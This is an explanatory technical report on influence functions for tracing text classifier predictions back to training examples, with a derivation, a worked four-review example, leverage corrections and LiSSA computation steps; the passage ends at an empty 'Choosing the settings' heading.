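# Influence functions for finding the training examples that drive text classifier predictions

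## What it means for a training example to drive a prediction

An influence function is a statistical formula that estimates how a fitted model would change if one of its data points counted for slightly more or less. Machine-learning researchers use it to trace predictions back to training data. For a given prediction, the formula gives every training example a number that estimates how far, and in which direction, that example pushed the output. The method suits text classifiers, which sort documents into categories such as positive and negative reviews, because a person can read the examples with the highest numbers.

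Most human readers would call the film review "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" negative. In an example from *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a survey by Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), a classifier mistakenly labels it positive, with a probability of 0.82 for positive and 0.18 for negative. The survey's examples are fictive, but this kind of error is common.

The classifier learned to treat the sentence that way from other reviews, which people had already labelled. The training data may contain many positive reviews of "handsome" costume dramas, very few uses of "unfulfilling", or a few negative reviews with the wrong label. Each explanation calls for a different fix, and we can't tell which is right from the five words of the *query* (the text whose prediction needs explaining) alone.

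### How a classifier learns from labelled text

Engineers usually build such a classifier in two stages. They start with a pretrained encoder, a neural network that has already been trained on a large amount of unlabelled text and turns a sentence into vectors, or lists of numbers. The standard example is Google's BERT. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) showed in *BERT* that adding one output layer is enough to adapt the encoder to a new task. In the second stage, fine-tuning, engineers add that layer and continue training on labelled examples. In the usual arrangement for sentiment, described in *PLEX* (2025), the encoder condenses the sentence into a single vector, and the new layer maps that vector to a probability for each label.

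Training measures the model's error with a loss, which is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.91 gives a loss of about 0.09, and a probability of 0.18, as in the suspense drama, gives a loss of about 1.71. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight (each adjustable number in the network), how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training moves all the weights a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient, then repeats this with the next batch of examples.

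In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) fine-tuned BERT on 10,000 film-review sentences, using batches of 32 and three passes through the data, for a total of a little over 900 steps. Each sentence appears in three of those steps, and every later step starts from weights that the sentence has already shifted. The final weights therefore mix the contributions of all the sentences and contain no record of what each one contributed.

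### Taking one example away

We can still define that contribution as the example's *leave-one-out effect*, which is the change in the model's confidence in its prediction for the query when we delete the example and retrain the model in the same way. If deleting a rave about a handsome costume drama lowers the suspense drama's positive probability from 0.82 to 0.80, the effect is −0.02, and the rave was helping to produce the mistake. If deleting a pan that contains "unfulfilling" raises it to 0.83, the effect is +0.01, and the pan was lowering the model's confidence in the mistaken prediction.

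This definition of "driving" a prediction is causal, so a training review may closely resemble the query and still have no effect on the prediction. The definition also misses some group effects. If the training set contains the same rave review twice, deleting either copy changes almost nothing because the other remains, even when the two together account for most of the error. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists such missed group effects among the reasons researchers increasingly question leave-one-out as a target.

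Retraining the model without each example in turn is slow. With 10,000 sentences and five minutes per run, it would take about 35 days of computing. One run per example isn't really enough, either, because fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, that can shift a prediction more than removing one sentence in 10,000 does. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on tracing predictions to data at scale, reports an experiment that measured the effects of just 50 training examples on GPT2-small, a small language model. Repeating everything over 50 random seeds took 2,550 training runs. The same procedure for 10,000 examples would take 500,050 runs.

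An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect without retraining the model. In ordinary training, each of the *n* examples has a weight of 1/*n* in the average loss. The influence function computes the rate at which the trained model, and therefore its prediction, would change as one example's weight moves from that value. Deleting the example lowers its weight by 1/*n*, which is a small change when *n* is 10,000, so multiplying the rate by this change gives an estimate of the leave-one-out effect. The calculation uses the gradient for the query, the gradient for the training example, and the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves around the trained weights. All three can be computed from the existing model.

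Han and colleagues needed about ten minutes on one graphics card to score all 10,000 training examples for a typical query. Each new query requires new scores, so fifty queries take about a working day, which is still much faster than retraining the model 10,000 times.

The slope may not give the right answer, and approximation error is only part of the reason. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that leave-one-out removes an example and retrains the model, while an influence function changes the example's weight infinitesimally and lets the model settle again nearby. They tested a simple image classifier for which they could compute the alternatives accurately, and found that removing an example and reweighting it could rank the training data differently. For a network like BERT, how closely the scores follow retraining needs to be measured.

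Influence functions give every training example an *influence score* for a given query. A positive score marks a *supporting example*, whose removal should lower the model's confidence in the label it actually chose. A negative score marks an *opposing example*, whose removal should raise that confidence. For the suspense drama, the supporting examples drove the error, so someone trying to fix the classifier would read them first.

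### The tasks and the data

Much of the evidence on influence functions for text classifiers comes from sentiment analysis and natural language inference. In sentiment analysis, the classifier predicts whether a text is favourable. In natural language inference, it predicts whether one sentence (the premise) makes another (the hypothesis) true.

The usual sentiment dataset is SST-2, a version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. In *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) took 11,855 sentences from film reviews on Rotten Tomatoes, split them into 215,154 grammatical phrases, and had three people rate each phrase. *GLUE* (2018), a benchmark of nine language tasks, uses only sentence-level labels and reduces them to positive or negative. One of the treebank's negative sentences is "This film doesn't care about cleverness,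 wit or any other kind of intelligent humor". Nearly all of its emotional words are positive, but the "n't" makes the sentence negative.

IMDB, Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, contains whole reviews, with 25,000 strongly opinionated ones for training and 25,000 for testing. Positive and negative labels are equally common, and according to the *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0* notes, no film has more than 30 reviews, because reviews of the same film tend to have similar ratings. An invented but typical negative review might praise the photography, complain about the plot for three paragraphs and end by telling people to stay at home. A long review gives a classifier far more text to use than a five-word one does, which also makes it harder to see what a query shares with an influential training example.

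*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, the standard collection for natural language inference. It has 433,000 sentence pairs from ten genres, 392,702 of them for training. For each premise, a crowdworker wrote one hypothesis that had to be true (entailment), one that had to be false (contradiction) and one that might be either (neutral). For instance, "At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11" entails "The Boston Center controller got a third transmission from American 11".

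Ten of the eleven words in that hypothesis also appear in the premise. This proportion is called the *lexical overlap*, and a classifier can label many pairs correctly by answering "entailment" whenever it is high. A feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of the task is called a *shortcut*. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) counts the MNLI training pairs in which every hypothesis word occurs in the premise. The shortcut gives the right answer for 2,158 of these pairs and the wrong one for 261.

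McCoy and colleagues then used templates to generate HANS, a diagnostic set of 30,000 pairs that detects models using word overlap as a shortcut. In every pair, all the hypothesis words appear in the premise, but only half the pairs are entailments. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors", though the words are identical. The BERT model they trained on MNLI did well on ordinary MNLI pairs but got 0% of such subject-object swaps right. Because the shortcut being tested is known, HANS is a good test bed for influence functions. If the model relies on overlap, the most influential training pairs should show it.

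### Which words, or which examples

The more familiar way to explain a text classifier is a saliency map, which scores each word of the query. Han and colleagues compute the score by combining the vector that represents the word at the network's input with the gradient of the loss for the predicted label. Words with positive scores support the prediction, and words with negative scores count against it. In the suspense drama example, a plausible map would highlight "handsome" as support for the prediction and "unfulfilling" as evidence against it.

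That locates the problem in the sentence but doesn't explain why "handsome" outweighs "unfulfilling". Han and colleagues describe this limitation as showing which inputs mattered but not why. Influence scores point to the training examples from which the model learned the association, such as half a dozen positive reviews containing "handsome" or one mislabelled negative review, and a developer can edit those examples.

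The two kinds of explanation should be related, and Han and colleagues tested whether they are. They deleted one word from a query, recomputed all the influence scores, and counted how many of the top 0.1% of training examples (ten out of 10,000) stayed in the top 0.1%.

| Word deleted from the query | Sentiment: top examples kept | Inference: top examples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest support for the prediction | 65.2% | 46.0% |
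| Middling saliency | 84.2% | 79.3% |
| Strongest evidence against it | 75.6% | 33.0% |

For sentiment, deleting the word that most supports the prediction changes the ranking of training examples the most, as one would hope if both methods track the same thing. For inference, the largest change comes from deleting the word that supposedly counted against the prediction, which is hard to reconcile with that idea. The samples were small (50 sentiment queries and 30 from HANS), and deleting a word from a sentence pair can easily change what the pair means, so the exact percentages don't deserve much weight. The disagreement still makes sense, because an inference label depends on how two sentences relate, and scores for single words can't capture a difference in word order.

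In one HANS query, the premise is "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the hypothesis is "The secretary encouraged the manager". The model correctly predicted entailment. One of the training examples that most strongly supported this prediction was a pair whose premise and hypothesis were both "Because you're having fun". The pair is on a different topic from the query, but in both examples every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. This suggests that the model got the right answer without working out the passive voice.

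A list of influential examples can only suggest why a classifier made a prediction, because the reader has to work out what the examples have in common. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that a training example can score highly because of another feature that tends to occur alongside the one of interest. They trained language models with and without the sentences that contained a given grammatical pattern or fact, and found that the influential examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the pattern or fact itself.

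### Where the method comes from

The idea is older than neural networks. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, worked in robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few bad data points cannot distort much. He treated influence as a derivative, the rate at which an estimate changes as a little extra data is added at one value. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, studied the effect of leaving out one data point and found that, for linear regression, an exact formula gives this effect without refitting the model. A point that fits badly may still have little influence. In one of Cook's examples, economic data for 1947 to 1962, the model fitted 1956 worst, but removing 1951 would change the estimates most.

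Neural networks have no such exact shortcut. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) made the derivative practical to compute for these models by approximating the step that involves the Hessian. They tested the method mainly on image classifiers, and Han and colleagues applied it to BERT in 2020.

The sign of an influence score differs from paper to paper. Koh and Liang report how the query's loss changes as a training example gains weight, so a helpful example, which lowers the loss, gets a negative score. Li and colleagues call influence positive when the change to the training data increases whatever they are measuring, so an example that supports a prediction gets a negative score if the change is its removal. Han and colleagues flip Koh and Liang's sign so that positive means support, and the rest of this report uses their convention. A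 score of −0.4 in Koh and Liang's notation is therefore written as +0.4 here.

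## The influence formula, with an example worked by hand

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the average loss, where the training examples' gradients cancel out. If one example counts slightly more in that average, the gradients no longer cancel, and the model's weights move until they cancel again. The derivation calculates how far the weights move and how that changes the query's loss.

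### Reweighting one example

Write θ for the full list of the model's weights, L(z) for the loss on a training example z, and R for the average loss over all *n* training examples. Now add a small extra amount ε of z's loss, so that training minimises

R + ε L(z)

θ(ε) denotes the resulting weights. At ε = 0, they are the weights we already have. At ε = −1/*n*, the extra term cancels z's share of the average, so θ(−1/*n*) gives the weights of the model retrained without z.

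At a minimum the gradient is zero. For every value of ε, then,

∇R + ε ∇L(z) = 0

with both gradients taken at θ(ε). The left side stays at zero as ε varies, so its derivative with respect to ε is zero too. At ε = 0 that derivative gives

H dθ/dε + ∇L(z) = 0

where H is the Hessian of the average loss. Strictly, the product rule produces one more term, ε times z's own second derivatives times dθ/dε, but it vanishes at ε = 0. (It matters again below, because removal happens at −1/*n* and not at zero.) Solving for the change in the weights gives

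dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The chain rule carries this over to the query q. Its loss changes at a rate equal to its own gradient multiplied by the movement of the weights:

dL(q)/dε = −∇L(q) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Multiplying this rate by −1/*n* gives the estimated effect of removing z, and the two minus signs cancel. The factor 1/*n* is the same for every training example and can't affect the ranking, so the influence score leaves it out:

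score = ∇L(q) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

If L(q) is the loss for the label the model chose, a positive score still marks a supporting example, because lower confidence in that label means higher loss. For example, a fall in confidence from 0.82 to 0.80 raises the loss by about 0.025. *FASTIF* (Guo, Rajani and colleagues, 2020) applies the same formula to a fine-tuned BERT but uses Koh and Liang's sign convention, which is the opposite of the one used here.

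The training example's gradient, ∇L(z), gives the direction and strength of its pull on the weights. The inverse Hessian adjusts that pull for what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training points. The weights hardly move where the average loss curves steeply, because any movement would raise the loss on the other examples a lot, but even a weak pull can move them far where the average loss is nearly flat. The query's gradient then converts the movement into a change in the query's loss. For a network with millions of weights the inverse Hessian has to be estimated, but with a single weight it is just a division.

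### Four reviews and one weight

Take a sentiment model that counts the positive words in a review, subtracts the negative ones, and multiplies the result *x* by its only weight, *w*. The label *y* is +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, and the loss is ½(*y* − *wx*)². The training set has four reviews:

- A has one positive word and a favourable label (*x* = 1, *y* = +1).
- B has two positive words and a favourable label (*x* = 2, *y* = +1).
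- C has one negative word and an unfavourable label (*x* = −1, *y* = −1).
- D has one positive word but an unfavourable label (*x* = 1, *y* = −1). It might read "not good", since the model counts "good" and ignores "not".

The best weight is the sum of *xy* divided by the sum of *x*², which is 3/7, or about 0.43. The Hessian of the average loss is the sum of *x*² divided by four, or 7/4.

The query is a favourable review with one positive word (*x* = 1, *y* = +1). The model predicts 3/7, so the *residual* (the label minus the prediction) is 4/7 and the loss is 0.163. In this model, the gradient is the negative of the residual times *x*, so the query's gradient is −4/7.

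Review A has the same *x* and *y* as the query, so its gradient is also −4/7. Its score is (−4/7) × (4/7) × (−4/7) ≈ 0.187, where the middle factor is the inverse of the Hessian. Dividing the score by four, the number of reviews, gives a predicted increase of 0.047 in the query's loss if A is removed. The table shows the same calculation for each review, next to the result of refitting *w* on the other three.

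| Removed review | Residual | Score | Predicted change in query loss | *w* after retraining | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4/7 | +0.187 | +0.047 | 1/3 | +0.059 |
| B | 1/7 | +0.093 | +0.023 | 1/3 | +0.059 |
| C | −4/7 | +0.187 | +0.047 | 1/3 | +0.059 |
| D | −10/7 | −0.466 | −0.117 | 2/3 | −0.108 |

The formula gets every sign right and correctly identifies D as the review that lowers the model's confidence most. C supports a positive prediction even though its label is negative, because a negative word with a negative label is evidence for a larger *w*, just as a positive word with a positive label is.

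The four scores add up to zero. This is always true at an exact minimum, because the gradients sum to zero there, so the total is a useful check on a small implementation.

The predicted sizes are less accurate. Removing A, B or C alone has exactly the same effect, but B's predicted effect is half that of A or C. B therefore ranks third among the supporting examples, when it should tie for first.

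### Leverage

B is different because its *x* is larger. In linear regression, an example's *leverage* measures how much its inputs let it pull the fit towards itself. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) describes it as a measure of whether those inputs are an outlier. With one weight, leverage is *x*² divided by the sum of *x*² over the training set, so it doesn't depend on the labels. B's leverage is 4/7, and the other three examples have 1/7 each.

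Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, point out that the influence estimate for linear regression ignores leverage, and that the exact change in the weights is the estimate divided by one minus the leverage. This multiplies the estimate by only 7/6 for A, C and D, but by 7/3 for B. Removing B lowers *w* by 0.095, compared with the estimated 0.041.

The missing factor is the term that vanished from the derivation at ε = 0. The influence formula uses a Hessian that still includes B, which supplies four of the seven units of curvature. Removing B leaves only three units to resist the change. A Newton step accounts for this by doing the same calculation with the removed example taken out of the Hessian. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) notes that the Newton step is exact for a quadratic loss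 like this one. However, it takes much more computation, because every removal needs a new inverse, while the influence formula uses one inverse for all of them.

The same error is easier to understand in terms of residuals. B looks unimportant because its residual is only 1/7, but that residual is small largely because B was in the training set. If the model were fitted on only the other three reviews, it would predict 2/3 for B, and the residual would be 1/3, which is 7/3 times as large.

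Geertsema and Geertsema (2026) show in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* that, for squared-error and logistic losses, a training example's influence on a prediction equals its residual times the rate at which the prediction would respond to a change in that example's label. Raising B's label by 0.1 would raise the query's prediction by 0.029, twice the effect of the same change to A. But B's residual is a quarter of A's, so its influence is half of A's. An example that the model fits exactly gets a score of zero, however strongly the prediction depends on its label, so a low score doesn't prove that the model learned nothing from it.

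Leverage explains only part of the gap. Correcting for it changes the predictions for A, B and C to +0.054, still short of the true +0.059, and moves the prediction for D further from the truth, to −0.136. The remaining error arises because the formula approximates the query's curved loss with a straight line. With squared loss, the true loss is always higher than this approximation, by 0.005 for A, B and C and by 0.028 for D, whose removal moves *w* furthest. Adding these amounts to the corrected predictions gives the exact answers. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) derives the corresponding remainder for an example's effect on its own loss.

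Repeated examples make the underestimate worse. A and C are mirror images, which makes them equivalent to two copies of one review in this model. Removing both raises the query's loss by 0.157, but their separate effects add up to only 0.118, and their influence estimates add up to 0.093. Hu and colleagues prove that in linear regression, removing two copies always shifts a prediction by more than twice as much as removing one. In this example, removing both shifts the prediction 2.4 times as much as removing one.

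In ordinary linear or logistic regression, the leverages add up to the number of weights, so the average leverage is the number of weights divided by the number of examples. With 10,000 training sentences instead of four, and the encoder frozen, a two-class output layer on BERT's 768-number sentence vector would have an average leverage of about 0.08, so the typical underestimate would be small. In logistic regression, an example's leverage also contains the factor *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted probability. That factor is about 25 times smaller at 0.99 than at 0.5, so examples the model is sure about have little leverage.

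The correction matters more when the model has nearly as many weights as training examples. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, tested it on logistic regression, dividing each estimate by one minus the leverage. On a spam filter with 3,294 word features and 4,137 emails, where the average leverage would be about 0.8 without regularisation, they removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training set at a time. Plain influence typically underestimated the effect, while the rescaled version stayed close to the result of retraining. On IMDB reviews, each represented by 512 numbers from BERT, plain and rescaled influence agreed when there were far more than 512 reviews, but plain influence became less accurate as the training set shrank. The correction takes almost no extra computation in a model this simple, so there is little reason to leave it out.

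### What a neural network does to the assumptions

The derivation assumes that the weights are at a minimum, the Hessian is invertible, the change is small, and the loss has second derivatives. When Koh and Liang applied the formula to a classifier whose loss has a kink, and so lacks a second derivative there, it considerably overestimated the effects until they replaced the kink with a smooth curve.

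The four-review model violates only the assumption that the change is small, because removing one review removes a quarter of its data. For a fine-tuned BERT, removing one sentence out of 10,000 is a small change, but the other two assumptions don't hold.

Engineers usually stop fine-tuning before the loss reaches its lowest point, so the gradients don't cancel, and further training would change the weights even if no examples were removed. Han and colleagues argue that the scores may still be usable, because the error acts roughly like a constant added to every example's influence. Adding a constant doesn't change the ranking, although it can change the sign of a score near zero. They also standardise the scores across the training set, which subtracts any such constant.

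The Hessian is harder to handle because the loss of a large network is flat in some directions and curves downwards in others. The flat directions mean the Hessian can't be inverted, and in the downward-curving ones the formula would move the weights the wrong way. The usual remedy is *damping*, which adds a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal. With a damping of 0.25, the Hessian in the example rises from 1.75 to 2, and all four scores shrink by an eighth. With many weights, damping barely affects the steeply curved directions but strongly suppresses the flat ones, so it can change how the examples rank.

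Koh and Liang tried this on a small image network that had not converged, with a damping of 0.01. For the 100 most influential training images, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. That is encouraging, but they retrained the network from its existing weights, and it had only 2,616 of them. Guo and colleagues' BERT has about 14.7 million trainable weights even with nine of its layers frozen.

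*Importance of training data points* (Rohit and Laird, 2024) summarises work by Bae and colleagues on why influence scores differ from the results of leave-one-out retraining. Most of the gap came from retraining from scratch instead of from the existing weights, from damping, and from stopping before convergence. Influence scores closely tracked a different quantity, the effect of removing an example while holding the model's outputs on the other training data near their current values. For a neural network, then, the formula estimates a more local effect than that of training without the review from the start.

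Theory gives stronger guarantees when the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped. This is true when training only BERT's last layer, but not when fine-tuning the whole model. Earlier guarantees required the loss to curve upwards by a minimum amount everywhere. In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins require this only near the Newton step. For logistic regression on random data, they also compare the distance between the influence estimate and the Newton step with the Newton step's own error. The ratio of the first to the second grows with the number of weights, roughly as its square root when one example is removed.

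### The last layer: residuals times similarity

The last layer also shows what the score depends on. The encoder turns a text into a vector *h*. The output layer multiplies *h* by a table of weights with one row per label, and the softmax function turns the results into probabilities. The residual is now a list with one number per label, which is 1 minus the predicted probability for the given label and 0 minus the predicted probability for every other label.

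The gradient of the loss with respect to each label's row of weights is minus that label's residual times *h*. The gradient in the one-weight model had the same form, with *x* in place of *h*.

Suppose we leave out the Hessian and multiply the query's gradient directly by the training example's, which is the method known as *gradient similarity*. Each term of the sum contains two residuals and two entries of *h*, so the sum splits into a product:

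score without the Hessian = (r_q · r_z) × (h_q · h_z)

Here r_q and r_z are the residuals of the query and the training example, and h_q and h_z are their vectors. The first factor measures how much the two examples push the label probabilities in the same direction. The second measures how similar the encoder's vectors for the two texts are. If either factor is zero, the score is zero. If the layer has a bias, it acts like an extra entry of 1 in every vector, which adds 1 to the similarity of every pair.

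The model calls the suspense drama from earlier positive with probability 0.82, so its residuals for that label are +0.18 (positive) and −0.18 (negative). A positive training review that the model calls positive with probability 0.90 has residuals of +0.10 and −0.10, which makes the first factor +0.036. A negative review that the model calls negative with probability 0.70 has residuals of −0.30 and +0.30, which makes the factor −0.108. If both reviews are equally similar to the query, the second has three times the effect of the first, in the opposite direction. Training examples with large residuals can therefore dominate the rankings.

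With two labels, the sign of the first factor depends only on whether the labels match. A training text with a positive similarity to the query therefore supports the prediction if it has the same label and opposes it otherwise. With three labels, the first factor can be positive even when the labels differ. Suppose an inference model gives a query 0.60 for entailment, 0.35 for neutral and 0.05 for contradiction, and gives a training pair labelled "contradiction" 0.05, 0.35 and 0.60 in the same order. The first factor is +0.08, because training on either example would lower the score for "neutral".

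Including the Hessian can reverse these signs. Koh and Liang computed scores without it for a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so all the similarities were positive or zero, and every training image with the query's label appeared helpful. The full formula identified many of those images as harmful. With the Hessian included, the score for a two-class logistic model like theirs still splits into residuals and similarity, but the similarity becomes h_q · H⁻¹ h_z, which gives less weight to feature directions in which the training data already constrain the model.

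Li and colleagues extend the split to whole networks, with one term for the query, one for the training example and one for how training connects them. In their analysis, leaving out the Hessian corresponds to taking one extra training step on the example, while keeping it corresponds to training until the model converges again. The two methods gave almost unrelated rankings on a simple image classifier, so gradient similarity, which leaves out the Hessian, measures something different from the full influence formula.

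The residual-times-vector form also appears in the last layer's weights. If training penalises their squared size and reaches a stationary point, the weights are a sum of the training texts' vectors, each multiplied by its residuals. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) uses this to write a prediction, before the softmax, as a weighted sum of similarities to training examples. The sum is exact, but its terms measure each example's contribution to the current weights, not the effect of removing it. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses the product of residual alignment and vector similarity to compare the tokens a language model generates, because this takes less computation than comparing full gradients.

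Researchers disagree about how well influence scores work when they are computed from the last layer alone. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, argue that the last layer makes different texts look too similar. In their news classifier, the average cosine similarity between two examples' gradients (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) rose from 0.035 in the first layer to 0.23 in the last. Large positive and negative scores then cancel out, and removing the examples ranked highest by last-layer scores changed predictions less than removing those ranked highest by first-layer scores. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) disputes this explanation and proves that including weights with high cancellation can improve the estimates.

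## Choosing what to explain and computing the scores

All the scores so far explain the loss on the label the model chose. The formula also works for any other number that varies smoothly with the model's weights, but a different choice can reorder the training examples and even turn a supporting example into an opposing one. Choosing carefully at the start can save hours of recomputing the scores.

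### Losses, logits and margins

A text classifier offers four usual candidates:

- The loss on the predicted label measures how confident the model is in the answer it gave. Han and colleagues use this one.
- The loss on the correct label measures how far the model is from the right answer. Guo and colleagues use this one, so for a misclassified query, the examples they call helpful are the ones that oppose the prediction.
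- A logit is the raw score for one label, before the softmax turns the scores into probabilities.
- A margin is the logit of one label minus the logit of another.

With only two labels, most of these choices produce the same ranking or its reverse, and only a single logit can produce a substantially different one. The probabilities depend only on the margin between the two logits, so the gradient of either loss is the margin's gradient times a constant. For the suspense drama, which the model classifies as positive with probability 0.82, the constant is −0.18 for the loss on "positive" and +0.82 for the loss on "negative". Switching from the predicted label to the correct one therefore multiplies every score by about −4.6, which reverses the ranking. The same applies to Han and colleagues' inference model, because they merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label.

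The choice matters when there are three labels. The model gives the earlier inference query probabilities of 0.60 for entailment, 0.35 for neutral and 0.05 for contradiction, and it gives the "contradiction" training pair the same probabilities in reverse order. The table shows the factor that multiplies the similarity of the two texts in the last layer when the Hessian is left out. A positive number means the training pair supports the answer in the left column.

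| What the score explains | Factor |
|---|---|
| Low loss on "entailment" | +0.08 |
| Low loss on "neutral" | −0.22 |
| High logit for "entailment" | −0.05 |
| Margin of "entailment" over "neutral" | +0.30 |
| Margin of "entailment" over "contradiction" | −0.45 |

Training on this pair lowers the logits for both wrong labels, but it lowers "neutral" much more than "entailment". The pair therefore raises entailment relative to neutral and lowers it relative to contradiction. The logit gives the opposite sign from the loss because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A logit can fall while its label becomes more likely, so it's a poor choice for explaining a single prediction.

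For a clear, correct prediction, the natural choice is the loss on the predicted label, which is also the correct label. For an error, the margin between the predicted label and the correct one is better because it directly measures the model's preference for the wrong label over the correct one. The loss on the predicted label would also credit training pairs that only helped rule out the third label. For a near tie, the margin between the two leading labels is the better choice, whichever is correct. Margins also help when a model is almost certain. In a two-label model that gives its answer a probability of 0.9999, the gradient of the loss is only a ten-thousandth the size of the margin's, and rounding errors can overwhelm it.

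### What else defines the score

Li and colleagues argue that an influence score has a definite meaning only once we have fixed the behaviour, the intervention and the training process. The behaviour is the number to explain. The intervention might be removing an example or giving it more weight. The training process, through which the model responds to the intervention, might be one gradient step, a local re-optimisation or a complete retraining. Two methods that differ in any of these can disagree even if both are exact.

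Their simple image classifier was a logistic regression trained on 20,000 images from FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. For each of 1,000 queries, they ranked 1,000 candidate training images under different definitions and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| What differs | Comparison | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
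| Behaviour | Loss and soft margin | 1.000 |
| Behaviour | Loss and hard margin | 0.747 |
| Behaviour | Loss and logit | 0.408 |
| Intervention | Removal and extra weight of 0.00001 | 0.980 |
| Intervention | Removal and extra weight of 0.1 | 0.771 |
| Training process | One gradient step and five steps | 0.957 |
| Training process | One gradient step and re-optimisation | 0.043 |

The hard margin subtracts the largest rival logit, while the soft margin subtracts a smooth blend of all the rival logits. The loss depends only on the soft margin, so the loss and the soft margin must rank the images identically. With two labels, the hard and soft margins are the same because there is only one rival. Each image's normal share of the average loss is 0.00005. An extra weight of 0.1 is 2,000 times that share, so unsurprisingly it has a different effect from removing the image.

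This disagreement is smaller at the top of the list. The top 5% of images under the loss and under the hard margin shared 93% of their members, and the loss and the logit shared 79%. But one gradient step (which corresponds to gradient similarity) and re-optimisation (which corresponds to the full influence formula) shared only 38%.

Li and colleagues then tried the practical task of finding wrong labels. They introduced random errors into 20% of the labels in a set of 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, trained a ResNet-18 image classifier, and ranked the training images by their estimated harm to its performance on 5,000 images with verified labels. The table shows what percentage of the top-ranked 10% had wrong labels. If the images were selected at random, about 20% would have wrong labels.

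| Method | Loss | Logit | Hard margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 51% | 39% | 51% |
| TracIn, which adds up gradient similarity over several stages of training | 54% | 83% | 70% |
| Influence function | 65% | 49% | 78% |

Replacing the loss with a logit greatly improved TracIn but made the influence function worse. The differences also appeared after retraining. Removing the top 10% raised test accuracy by 2.2 percentage points when the influence function used the hard margin, by 1.4 when it used the loss, and by only 0.1 when it used the logit. But when only 5% of the labels were wrong, the influence function did much better with the loss than with the hard margin.

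These results come from images and average over thousands of queries, so they don't establish what to use for a single sentence, but Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in text. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a generative language model, on science questions and looked for training examples with wrong answers. Scores computed for the answer token reached an average precision of 0.64 to 0.94, compared with 0.11 to 0.13 for scores computed from the loss on the accompanying explanation. If a generative model serves as a classifier, the scores should therefore explain the token that carries the label rather than the whole response.

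The training process includes the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that follow an example's effect through the recorded steps of training. Most of these methods assume plain gradient descent, but engineers usually train language models with AdamW, which rescales each weight's steps. For GPT-2 at a typical learning rate, accounting for AdamW raised the scores' rank correlation with the true effects from 0.43 to 0.83. The influence formula instead assumes that training reached a minimum, so its scores can't reflect the optimiser's path.

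### The calculation, line by line

The Hessian makes the scores hard to compute. For the 14.7 million trainable weights in Guo and colleagues' BERT, it would have about 216 trillion entries and take up some 860 terabytes. Inverting it would be even harder because the work grows with the cube of the number of weights, as *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) notes.

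Fortunately, the score doesn't need the inverse itself. It needs only the inverse multiplied by the query's gradient, which is a list of 14.7 million numbers. Koh and Liang computed this list with LiSSA, a method that Agarwal and colleagues published in 2017. In the steps below, λ is the damping, *c* the scale, *B* the batch size and *J* the depth:

1. Compute the gradient of the query's loss and call it *v*. To explain a margin, use the gradient of minus the margin, which keeps positive scores for supporting examples.
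2. Set *s* equal to *v*.
3. Draw *B* random training examples and multiply the Hessian of their average loss by *s*. Call the result *h*.
4. Replace *s* with *v* + *s* − (*h* + λ*s*)/*c*.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until they have run *J* times.
6. Divide *s* by *c*.
7. For every training example, multiply its gradient by *s*, entry by entry, and add up the products. The sum is its influence score.

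Step 3 uses standard software to compute the Hessian times *s* directly, without building the Hessian. This product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move in the direction *s*. According to *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), computing it once takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and accurate results often take thousands of repetitions.

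The loop works because *s* stops changing only when (*h* + λ*s*)/*c* equals *v*, and at that point *s*/*c* is the damped inverse Hessian times *v*. In the four-review model, the query's gradient is −0.571 and the curvature, including damping of 0.25, is 2. With a scale of 4, step 4 adds *v* to half the old *s*, which gives −0.857, −1.000, −1.071 and so on towards −1.143. Dividing −1.143 by 4 gives −0.286, which equals −0.571 divided by 2. With a scale of 1, *s* would alternate between −0.571 and 0 forever.

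### Choosing the settings

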